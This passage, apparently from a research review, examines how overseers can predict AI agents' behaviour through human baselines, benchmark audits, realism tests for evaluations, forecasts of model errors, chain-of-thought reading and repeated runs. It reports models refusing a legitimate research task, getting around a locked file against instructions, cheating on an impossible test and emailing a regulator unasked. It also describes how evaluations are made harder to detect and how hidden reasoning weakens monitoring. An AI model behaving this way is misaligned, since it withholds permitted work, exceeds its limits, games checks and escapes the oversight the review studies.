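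This is evidence that the information available to an agent can matter a great deal. An overseer who had played the games normally and found them easy would have badly mispredicted GPT-5.6 Sol's performance in the standard setup. She might have predicted it better if she had played under the model's restriction. Researchers could approximate that restriction by having a different person make each move, with access only to the record of earlier moves and the previous players' notes. If these teams struggled in the same games as the model, their failures would help predict the model's.

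Position can't explain everything, however, because some models failed where others succeeded. In the same autumn that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, ARC Prize listed Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 2.6%, although the human baseline was the same for all three. The baseline also didn't predict how a single model's scores would differ between two games that had both met the foundation's standard for being easy for people. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero in the standard setup and 97.1% with a harness built at Duke University, but on the other game it scored zero with or without the harness.

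The text format may still have been holding models back, although the foundation took the 97.1% as proof that it wasn't. The Duke harness let the model write code to transform what it had seen, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports a single trial in which Gemini 3.1 Pro failed a level presented as numbers and passed it as an image.

Before the launch, after testing about 500 people, ARC Prize expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. But GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting and with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now thinks the strongest models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. This is only one failed forecast, but the people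 who made it knew the games and the human results better than almost any overseer would.

These results are compatible with METR's. METR chose tasks that resemble ordinary software work, much of which is in models' training data, and compared tasks of very different lengths. The ARC Prize Foundation excluded language, familiar symbols and resemblance to existing games from its puzzles, and kept only those that some people could solve in half an hour. How hard people find a task is probably a better guide to how an agent will do on a billing ticket than on a puzzle designed to be unlike anything in its training.

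Action counts and success rates can't show whether a person and a model went wrong for the same reason. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they explored the games, and matched their guesses and plans to their actions. If a player and a model both waste 50 moves, such records could show that the player misunderstood the goal while the model lost track of a wall.

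### Equal budgets and a shared assistant

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) puts people and models in much more similar positions. Its eight tasks test how well someone designs machine-learning experiments and learns from the results. The researcher, whether a person or a model, describes each experiment in words. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. It is not told whether the researcher is a person or a model. Each researcher gets up to 40 hours of computing time on one high-end graphics processor and 120 hours overall. After an experiment, all researchers see the same kind of score, but not the final test score.

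The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat that baseline. On average, the experts' best attempts took 2.3 times as much computing time as the model to reach the same score (95% interval: 1.15 to 4.37).

Some conditions still differed. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reviewing the relevant research beforehand, though they described the coming task only in outline. They did not allow experts to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The average human run cost $9,123 in pay and computing, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5, even though their computing budgets were equal. Each model also made six attempts at a task, compared with one each by two experts, so the variation in results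 is better measured for the models.

Equalizing the computing budget and the coding assistant makes this a good comparison of ability, because an expert who writes code slowly isn't at a disadvantage. The comparison is much less useful for predicting results on individual tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn report that a model's advantage or disadvantage often differed between tasks by orders of magnitude, so an overseer who knew only the average of 2.3 could be badly wrong about the next task.

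Feedback may also affect the results. In modified versions of four tasks, the researchers withheld the scoring method and practice scores from two models. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts worked only on the original versions, so nobody knows whether their efficiency would have fallen as much.

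The most useful finding for an overseer is that people and models behaved differently under these similar conditions. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this. It also combined several training runs into one experiment, whereas experts usually changed one thing at a time. It rarely stopped runs early except for a technical fault. An expert who used her own next step to predict the model's would often have been wrong, despite having the same task, assistant and budget.

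If she had known that the model doesn't check for random variation, she might have predicted that it would mistake a lucky result for a real improvement. But she would have learned about this habit from the model's earlier runs, since her own attempt would show her only what a careful person does.

Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, which they call its propensities, and leave propensities out of their framework. A human baseline measures what a system can do. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused to do one of TasteVal's eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data, which is reasonable in a test of research skill. But an overseer who had assigned that task would have got no work from either model, and an expert who had just completed it under the same budget would have had little reason to expect a refusal.

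## Checking tasks and test scenarios from the agent's side

A person who has an agent's observations and tools can also check whether the agent has what it needs to succeed, which is simpler than predicting what it will do. AI developers check coding tasks this way. They also check tests of misconduct for anything in the agent's input that reveals that it is a test. Researchers have measured the results of some of these checks, while others are supported only by developers' advice to each other.

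### Coding tasks with missing requirements

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, gives an agent the code of a real project and a user's report of a problem. The agent changes the code, and hidden tests then determine whether the change is correct. The tests come from the project's own fix, so they may require behavior that isn't described in the report.

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. They flagged 38.3% because the issue description left too much unclear, and 61.1% because the tests might reject a correct fix. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these or other faults and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

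One faulty task came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function ignored a setting called "copy" and asked whether they were missing something. The maintainers decided to retire the setting, and the hidden test required a warning in the exact words they had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't read. An agent would fail the test if it made the setting work, or if it retired the setting but worded the warning differently. Anyone who compared the user's report with the test could predict the failure without knowing how the agent worked.

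As with the billing repair, that forecast required information the agent didn't have. Overseers can tell from the report that the request is vague, but they need to see the test to know that a reasonable answer will fail it.

The reviewers' judgments did separate hard tasks from easier ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the verified tasks, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. The reviewers had kept about 32% of the tasks, so GPT-4o probably solved about 8% of the ones they rejected. The estimate is rough, partly because OpenAI also changed the software that runs the tests. Success rates also rose among tasks with similar estimated repair times, so the reviewers had not just removed the longest ones.

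The review probably removed too many tasks, as OpenAI acknowledges. Three developers rated each task, and one serious objection was enough to discard it. If each developer independently made a wrong objection to 10% of sound tasks, the three together would discard about 27% of them.

### What the reviewers missed

By early 2026, the best models solved about 80% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required a function name that the task description didn't give. One task's description covered only one of the three problems that the original repair had fixed, but its tests covered all three.

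About 82 faulty tasks had therefore each got past three reviewers. OpenAI doesn't explain how, but the curse of knowledge may have contributed, because a reviewer who has read the tests can easily think the requirements in them are obvious. Asking reviewers to write down their own fix before seeing the tests would guard against this.

Some of the reviewers' predictions were also wrong. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that they had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly require. The reviewers were right that the input lacked this information, but the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes, which it had learned in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

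It later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, yet the best models had passed 80.3% of its 731 public tasks. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would pass only about 70%, so these models must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes, and a reviewer who finds one should predict an undeserved success. The models may again have learned some of the missing requirements in training.

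In this audit, AI agents with access to the project's code investigated suspicious tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. They counted 200 broken tasks. A second group, made up of engineers who first judged each task from its description, tests and original repair, counted 249. OpenAI gave its agents the code because an unclear description often makes sense to someone who studies the nearby code. So an overseer who reads an agent's instructions without using its tools may think more is missing than really is.

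Screening also makes a benchmark less like ordinary work. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that engineers rarely get problems as clearly described as those in SWE-bench Verified. An agent will probably succeed less often on a company's own tickets than on the benchmark.

### Why the check doesn't need a human-like agent

Suppose the scikit-learn maintainers could equally well have chosen another wording for their warning. Call the two wordings X and Y. An agent that has only the user's report and the project's code gets the same input in both cases, so it has the same chance of writing X in both. It can't write X and Y at once, which means that

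*P*(success if the test requires X) + *P*(success if the test requires Y) ≤ 1

With ten equally likely wordings, no agent could average better than 10%, whatever its policy. An overseer can therefore find that a task lacks essential information from just the agent's input and the task's requirements, without the idea of the agent's policy that she would need to predict its next action.

The argument applies only to information that the agent can't get anywhere, including from its training, and GPT-5.2's success with "edit_only" shows how hard that is to establish. The billing agent could have found the settings file with its command line, so a reviewer could have warned that nothing pointed to the file but couldn't have concluded that the ticket was impossible. A reviewer also can't use the argument to predict which wrong answer the agent will give.

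An agent can also fail a task when it has all the information it needs. A reviewer checking for missing information would have approved METR's file-encoding task, in which agents overlooked the command they needed.

### Whether a test looks real to the agent

Researchers test agents for misconduct by putting them in invented situations, such as one where an agent learns that it will be shut down and has a way to prevent it. An overseer can use the result as a forecast only if the agent would behave the same way in real use. An agent that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, or worse because it thinks its actions have no consequences.

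The agent sees a system prompt, tool descriptions, files and the results of its commands, and any of these could reveal the test, even if the situation may seem plausible to someone who reads a summary of it. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), the model Kimi K3 commented that an invented identifier looked like a "fake mocked value". A reviewer would have to read the same text as the agent to notice that the identifier looks fake.

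If a reviewer finds a contradiction in the agent's input, the input contains a clue that the scenario is a test, regardless of how the agent thinks. If she finds none, the agent may still notice something she missed, because it has learned from far more code and logs than she has. To conclude that a test is convincing, she has to assume that what convinces her would also convince the agent.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) recruited 100 participants with a background in AI to rate 100 test scenarios on five-point scales, with five participants rating each scenario. The reported score for overall realism is 4.10, but it averages in questions about whether the user's intent was clear, whether the issue was important and whether the scenario tested the right behavior. The two ratings that bear most directly on realism were lower, at 3.91 for how natural the exchange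 felt and 3.86 for how likely it was in real use. The participants didn't rate any real conversations for comparison, so it's hard to know what a score of 3.9 means. The ratings also can't show whether a model would believe the scenarios were real.

### Models as judges of realism

Researchers can ask models directly whether a conversation is a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5.

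The models' answers depended on details that a human reviewer might not think to check. In one experiment, all six models rated conversations involving Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, mainly because of its writing style. The wording of the question also mattered. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind some SWE-bench tasks, it almost never identified them as tests, but when they asked about the tasks' origin, it usually did. These scores measure what a model can recognize when asked, but it may not consider the question while working.

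Other researchers have tried to make the tests harder to recognize, mostly using Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. In Petri, one model invents the situation, plays the user and makes up the results of the tested agent's tool calls. The UK AI Security Institute found that this model often invented suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) copied Claude Code's tools by inspecting the requests that the real program sends to Anthropic. They then reran tasks from their own use of Claude Code in the simulated version. Because the tasks were the same, a model could only tell the two apart by differences in the environment. Given one real and one simulated record, most models were wrong more often than right, and the best identified the simulation 62% of the time.

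They could still recognize the institute's sabotage tests, in which an agent had a chance to undermine safety research. Better copies of tools and files can't hide that a task is unusual. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found the same with a test about shutdown. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake real conversations for tests when the user asked for something harmful.

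Souly and colleagues argue that an agent's suspicion that it is being tested need not make a forecast inaccurate. If a task would make the agent equally suspicious in real use, its behavior in the test is still a fair guide to its behavior there. This argument applies only to tasks that come up in real use, and many of the most dangerous ones haven't yet.

### Making tests harder to recognize

Several of these studies use a measure called the realism win rate. A judge model gets one test and one real record and picks the one that seems more real. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the test, so the rate would be about 50% if the judge couldn't tell them apart.

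Kissane and colleagues gave the model running the test a collection of real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a second copy of the tested model criticize each planned step of the test and choose the most realistic version. In a separate experiment with coding tasks, they ran the tested agent inside a real harness such as Claude Code. Lim and Neo cut real coding sessions off partway and had a model continue them, playing both the user and the computer.

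| Study | Change to the test | Tested model | Win rate before, % | Win rate after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Real prompts, tools and code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 | 32.8 |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Criticism from the tested model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Criticism from the tested model | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Real harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 21 |
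| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Real harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 3 |
| Lim and Neo | Continuation of a real session | Three models combined | 29 | 42 |

The studies used different judges and different real records, so the rows don't show which method is best. Lim and Neo's result is the strongest relative to its own standard, because the real sessions they continued scored only 43% against other real sessions, but that comparison uses only ten source sessions. The results for Opus 4.8 show that a test that fools one model fairly often may rarely fool another.

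More realistic tests don't always change the agent's behavior. Kissane and colleagues gave agents a programming test that was impossible to pass and told them not to alter it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the realistic version as in the original. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested a wider range of situations and found changes. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps without being asked, such as emailing a regulator, but in the more realistic ones it raised its concerns with the people it was working for. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more likely to go along with harmful requests, which now emerged gradually during routine work instead of being announced. An overseer who relied on the original tests would have expected the wrong kinds of misconduct from both models. But the more realistic tests also changed the situations themselves, so these differences don't show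 how much recognizing a test affects behavior.

### Situations, models and people

A realistic enough test can help show how much an agent's behavior depends on its situation. Lim and Neo continued 100 sessions in three ways with each of three models. In one version, the agent had to publish its changes, but the system rejected its login and a colleague's working login was in a nearby file. In another, it had to edit a locked file. In the third, the user asked questions, such as why some code was slow, but never requested a change.

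They rated from 1 to 10 how far each agent exceeded what the user had asked for. Each model's average rating varied by 0.47 to 0.67 points between situations, while the average for each situation varied by at most 0.43 points between models. So an overseer who knew only the situation would have had a slightly better basis for predicting overreach than one who knew only the model. By contrast, when He and colleagues studied economic choices, different models gave very different answers to the same prompt.

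Some predictions still depended on which model was used. When the project's standing instructions prohibited getting around the lock, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 sometimes continued. An overseer who read that instruction and expected the agent to obey it, because she would have, would have been wrong about Kimi K3.

Knowing what people do in these situations would help. If most programmers would also unlock the file, an overseer could predict that choice by imagining what a colleague would do, and she might not consider it misconduct. Neither Lim and Neo nor Petrova and Burden collected people's own choices. Researchers could do so by giving programmers the same half-finished sessions with the same rejected login. But the programmers would probably know that they were in a study, and they wouldn't risk their jobs by using a colleague's login. Their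 choices might be as poor a guide to real behavior as those of an agent that has recognized a test.

### Developers' advice on contexts and tools

Developers also check an agent's input in everyday work to find out why it makes mistakes. Zhang recommends that they limit themselves to the text the agent has, which he put at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens in 2025, and ask whether it is sufficient and coherent. He suggests doing a full task under the same limit. He also recommends asking the model whether any instruction is ambiguous, which can catch problems that developers overlook because of what they already know.

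Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* applies the same idea to tool descriptions. It advises developers to describe a tool as they would to a new employee, explaining the specialized terms and relationships they would normally take for granted. It also recommends precise names for a tool's inputs, such as "user_id" instead of "user".

An invented case shows why the names matter. The billing company gives its agent a tool called "list_invoices" with the description "Lists the invoices for a user" and one input, called "user". The tool's programmers wrote it for checking on staff, so they know that "user" means the employee who issued the invoice. Customer 4417 then files a ticket saying the company charged her twice in March. The agent enters 4417. An employee has the same number, so the tool returns that employee's invoices instead of an error. None of them is a duplicate, so the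 agent reports that the customer was mistaken.

The programmers are unlikely to foresee this because they know what "user" means. The outside engineer, given only the ticket and the description, would either enter 4417 herself or ask whose number it should be. Either response would show that the input is unclear, and she doesn't have to think like the model to find the problem. The company could rename the input "issuing_employee_id", state in the description that the tool can't search by customer, and add another tool that can.

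Some gaps in an agent's knowledge aren't worth filling. According to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent*, Claude didn't know enough about Claude Code to answer some users' questions about it. The developers could have added the information to the system prompt, but users rarely asked such questions, and the extra text would have interfered with Claude's main job of writing code.

The evidence for this advice is mostly experience. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the best score at the time on SWE-bench Verified after precise changes to tool descriptions, but doesn't give the score before those changes. Nor does it compare developers who tried working from the agent's context with developers who didn't. Most of the advice came from repeatedly revising tools with Claude Code's help and measuring the results. Measured performance improved even for tools that Anthropic's researchers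 had already written carefully. The best way to group tools by name also differed between models, which nobody could have learned by reading the names.

Some mistakes don't come from missing information. When Anthropic launched a web search tool, Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to its searches, which made the results worse. A person attempting the same searches would have had no reason to add the year. Anthropic noticed the habit in Claude's own searches and corrected it by improving the tool's description.

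## Forecasts from track record, explanations and other models

Anthropic caught Claude's "2025" habit by looking at past searches, so a company considering putting people in an agent's position has to weigh other uses of their time. Those people could instead study the agent's past results, read its written reasoning, or have another model make the forecast.

### Fifty past answers

The most direct comparison uses a model that is now very old. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) asked people to predict Vicki, a visual question-answering model that took a picture and a question about it and picked one of 1,000 fixed answers. Its mistakes followed patterns. When asked for the color of a small object, it often named the main color of the whole picture. It tended to answer "2" to any question about how many there were, and about half the time its answer was already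 fixed by the middle of the question. It also couldn't reject a false premise, so it would name a color for a woman's shirt in a picture with no woman in it.

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) measured how quickly people pick up such patterns. Each of 280 online workers got one question, such as "What room is this?", with 100 pictures. Some predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. After each of the first 50 pictures, one group learned what Vicki had done. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

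| Forecaster | Predicting success or failure, % right | Predicting the exact answer, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Always names the most common result | 58 | 13 |
| Always names the most common answer to that question | – | 31 |
| Person who sees the picture and the question | 63 | 21 |
| The same, after 50 examples with feedback | 76 | 51 |

All the workers saw what the model received, so those without feedback were close to a matched position. They were ten percentage points less accurate at predicting exact answers than a forecaster who ignores the picture and always gives Vicki's usual answer. Workers with feedback were 20 points more accurate than that forecaster. The picture helped people only once they had some idea of the model's policy, as the log-loss formula implies.

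The exact-answer task was unusually hard for anyone relying on their own reaction, because the researchers paired questions with random pictures. An earlier study had found that about 79% of such pairs make no sense. For example, a person has no answer of their own to "What color is the umbrella?" when the picture has no umbrella. In the other task, the questions matched the pictures, and people without feedback beat the base rate by about four points. The workers also practiced on the same question they were tested on, so the experiment doesn't show whether seeing 50 answers to one question would help anyone predict an answer to a different one.

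Chandrasekaran and colleagues also gave some workers explanations of the model's internal state. One was a bar chart of its confidence in its top five answers, without the answers. Another highlighted the words and the parts of the picture that the model weighted most heavily, and a third marked the regions that most supported its leading answer. None of these made a statistically significant difference, whether workers saw them with feedback, without it, or only during practice. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

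Yet the model's internal state contained information about its failures. A small neural network that received the question and a standard description of the picture predicted success or failure with 65% accuracy. With the maps of supporting regions in place of that description, it reached 73%, and a network that received the model's probabilities for all 1,000 answers reached 81%. The maps therefore helped a program predict failures, although they hadn't measurably helped people. The networks had learned from far more examples than any worker saw, so their scores don't show that they were better learners.

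### Judging ability from a few examples

Overseers rarely get feedback on 50 near-identical cases. They usually have to decide about a ticket that differs from everything in the log, so they must predict how the agent will do on it from how it did on other tasks. People mostly make this prediction by assuming that what is hard for a person is also hard for the machine.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested how people predict ChatGPT's performance on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of them correctly and people answered 67%, but ChatGPT's results did not correlate with the share of people who failed each problem. One group of 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's results, and another group of 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people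 who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of the chance of solving it by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants therefore gave human difficulty about half as much weight when predicting ChatGPT, although it should have had almost no effect on those predictions.

Participants then saw one of the results and could revise their forecasts. A failure on a problem that people find easy lowered their expectations more than a failure on a hard one, and success on a hard problem raised them more than success on an easy one. This is sensible if ability is a single quantity. For example, a person who can't do 7 × 8 probably can't do calculus. In an earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people likewise expected an AI agent's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

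A longer record did not fully correct the mistake. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw whether each choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who would do ten more problems of each type. The best choice was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, which would solve an average of 14.4 of the 20. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it all 20 problems, a choice that would solve an average of 13.2. When the researchers presented it as an anonymous black box, only 15% did so, and the share who made the best choice rose from 55% to 73%.

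Seeing 50 examples helped people a lot with Vicki, but 60 examples left many people wrong about the AI. One possible reason is that these participants saw only the results of whichever helper they picked. Another is that Vicki's habits were visible in the pictures, while the mathematics problems required people to notice that a familiar pattern was missing, which is much harder.

How strange a mistake seems also affects what people conclude from it. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real errors by Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot whose answers were mostly very helpful. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where in the car to install the seat and an answer about brands of baby food are both unhelpful, but the second seems stranger. The researchers compared pairs of errors that parents had rated as equally useless. The stranger errors reduced people's belief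 in the chatbot's performance by 80% more. After seeing them, 39% of participants chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the less strange errors.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 human judgments of whether a language model would correctly answer questions from 79 tests, ranging from law to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer one question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. For most random pairs, no one revised their estimate, so Vafa and colleagues searched for pairs that prompted revisions. These revisions were often reasonable but wrong. For example, after seeing Llama-2 70B correctly track which soccer players swapped positions, people became more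 confident that it would solve a puzzle with almost the same wording, but it failed.

Vafa and colleagues compared eight models by how well people's expectations would match their results. They report that GPT-4 matched best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a great deal, because people would trust it with questions it gets wrong. The second result rests on a tiny difference. At the strictest setting, where the score is almost entirely the average doubt about questions that a model fails, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the highest score at 0.392. People would therefore have given either model a roughly 60% chance of correctly answering questions it was going to fail. These estimates came from a program trained to imitate participants' revisions, since nobody made direct forecasts for all the questions. The experiment is better evidence that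 people learn little from one example than that stronger models mislead them more.

A newer experiment complicates the idea that people react badly when an AI fails in unhuman ways. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed once, three times or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on a new diagram and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. They bid an average of 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five failures. But bids did not differ significantly between those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams (23 cents) and those who had seen it fail on complex ones (25 cents).

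These bids don't measure forecasts very well. Someone who cares only about the average payoff and expects success 90% of the time should bid close to 45 cents, yet people who had seen nine successes out of ten bid only 27 cents. They may have disliked the risk, or doubted their own ability to write the instructions for the tool. Anthis and colleagues suggest that what matters is how clearly users can see where a tool fails, even if it doesn't fail as a person would. Users know that a calculator can't hold a conversation and can predict what it will do with a sum, and Vicki's "2" is similarly predictable.

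### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer or act. An overseer who reads this reasoning might not need the agent's observations, tools and constraints, since the text seems to contain the agent's reasons for acting.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which parts of a model's written reasoning matter. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve simple arithmetic problems, then deleted one sentence of the reasoning and had the model rewrite a later one. If its meaning changed, the later sentence had depended on the deleted one. Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions. In each, they had to pick which of four sentences a later sentence depended on, and they also saw how the later sentence would change without the correct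 one.

Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant got 48%. People who spent longer on a question did no better, and neither did those who had a scientific background or often used AI. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Participants were right on 38% of questions about DeepSeek-R1 but only 21% of those about Qwen-3. The Qwen-3 figure is below chance, so readers were often drawn to the wrong sentence.

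In one example, a model is given a problem about a runner who does three sprints of 60 meters, three times a week, and its reasoning includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." That sentence depended on an earlier remark, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without the remark, the model began to work out what to find first. Most readers would expect the sentence to depend on the earlier restatement of the problem, which includes the distance. Deleting the restatement changed nothing, presumably because the model still had the distance in the original problem.

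This makes the test harsh on readers. If an essential fact appears twice, the test counts both mentions as irrelevant because neither is essential on its own. The test also measures whether people can identify causes, while an overseer wants to know what the agent will do next. If the billing agent writes that the default tax rate must be wrong and that it will change the rate in tax.py, she can predict the edit without knowing which earlier sentence produced the idea. Levy and colleagues' result matters more when she wants to change the agent's behavior or predict what it would do if the ticket were slightly different, because she will get both wrong if she picks out the wrong cause.

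Reasoning text also doesn't exist until the agent is at work. An overseer can use it to anticipate the next step, but not to decide on Monday which of 40 tickets to hand over. It may also become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent's bad behavior are weakening, partly because models can do more without writing anything down. The institute gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

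An overseer can still read the ticket and the log in that case, so the agent's observations should stay useful for longer than its reasoning does. But she then has the problem in Arbital's sudoku example, where two parties had the same puzzle and only one had worked through it. If the agent can do 40 minutes of work between reading a log and typing a command, she may still be far from able to predict the command after reading the same log.

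### Asking a model, or running it

Another copy of a language model has everything the model learned in training, which a person can't acquire. So one might expect a copy to forecast an agent's behavior much better than any person given the agent's observations, tools and constraints.

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to this. In a simulated house, two agents shared a chore such as moving plates to the kitchen. One controlled a robot and the other a simulated human, and the same language model ran both. Before each of its own moves, an agent predicted its partner's next action. No people took part, so the results concern models as forecasters and are not direct evidence about human overseers.

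At first, each agent had to find the objects itself, though in some runs agents in the same room could also see what the other was doing or share what they knew about the objects. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B did best, naming the right type of action, such as picking something up or opening it, 35% of the time for the human and 33% for the robot. When both agents knew the position of every object in the house, the best results rose to 44% and 46%. Guessing the type at random would be right 7% or 11% of the time, so the models had learned something about their partners. But the best forecasts were still wrong more than half the time, even though the forecaster knew where every object was and its partner was a copy of itself.

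Accuracy is higher under a looser rule that also accepts the action the partner is already performing, with the same Llama model reaching 56%. An agent told that its partner is walking down the hallway can answer "navigate" without anticipating anything, and removing credit for such answers cut accuracy by about a third on average. Researchers who test people on an agent's next step could overstate accuracy in the same way if the record they show includes a command that is still running.

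Requiring agents to make forecasts also lowered the task completion rate in 15 of 16 comparisons under limited information, by as much as 7 percentage points. Szlatincsán and colleagues think the agents acted on what they expected instead of what they saw, and left work undone because they assumed their partner would do it. The instruction to predict also made the prompts longer, which may explain part of the drop.

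The forecasters in this experiment knew the partner's world but did not have the exact instructions in its prompt, its record of earlier steps or its reasoning. The researchers had set the models to give their most likely output every time, so a copy of a Llama planner given the partner's prompt would almost always have chosen the same action. Running a copy of the agent's model on the agent's input uses the agent's policy itself, whereas asking a model what the agent will do relies on that model's ideas about agents, much as people's forecasts of GPT-4o relied on their own preferences in the experiment by He and colleagues.

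AI companies have begun to forecast in the second way. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecast misaligned behavior by simulating deployment on its internal Codex traffic. A company with an ordinary coding agent can do something similar on a small scale by copying the project, running the agent on the same ticket many times and counting how often it takes each action.

Repeated model runs are a strong alternative to putting a person in a matched position. At TasteVal's average costs, one person's attempt costs as much as 32 by Claude Opus 5.5. If the billing agent edits tax.py in 70% of runs, an estimate from 32 runs will typically be off by about 8 percentage points, which adds only about 0.02 bits to the 0.88-bit log loss of forecasting exactly 70%. One engineer's attempt yields a single action and no probability.

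Running the agent has limits too. If a dangerous action never occurs in 32 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 9% (at 95% confidence). Some tasks can't be rehearsed because they involve sending real payments or writing to real customers. An agent that recognizes the copy as a test may also behave differently in it. Finally, overseers can't tell from the runs alone which results are wrong. All 32 billing agents might report that the bug is fixed, so someone who knows the program still has to check the edits.

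### What the agent's position adds to its record

The methods differ most in what a company must already have before it can use them.

| Method | What it requires | Use on a new kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Results of past runs and almost no time | Poor, unless the new task resembles the old ones |
| Person who studies past cases | Dozens of cases with feedback | Good if the agent's habits carry over |
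| Reading the reasoning | A run already in progress | Possible, but only for the next step or so |
| Asking a model | A description of the situation | Possible, with doubtful accuracy |
| Running the agent on a copy | The same model and a safe, realistic copy of the project | Good, as far as the copy is realistic |
| Matched position | The agent's prompt and tools, and a person who doesn't know the answer | Good for finding missing information, uncertain for predicting actions |

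Studying a record takes little time or money. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' workers studied 100 pictures in about 10 minutes when they predicted success or failure, and 24 minutes when they predicted exact answers. They were paid an average of $3.44 each. An agent's run takes much longer to read than a one-word answer, so reading 50 of them could take days. Even so, the company has to read each run only once, while an outside engineer has to work through every new ticket from the beginning. That took METR's contractors more than an hour even for small repairs.

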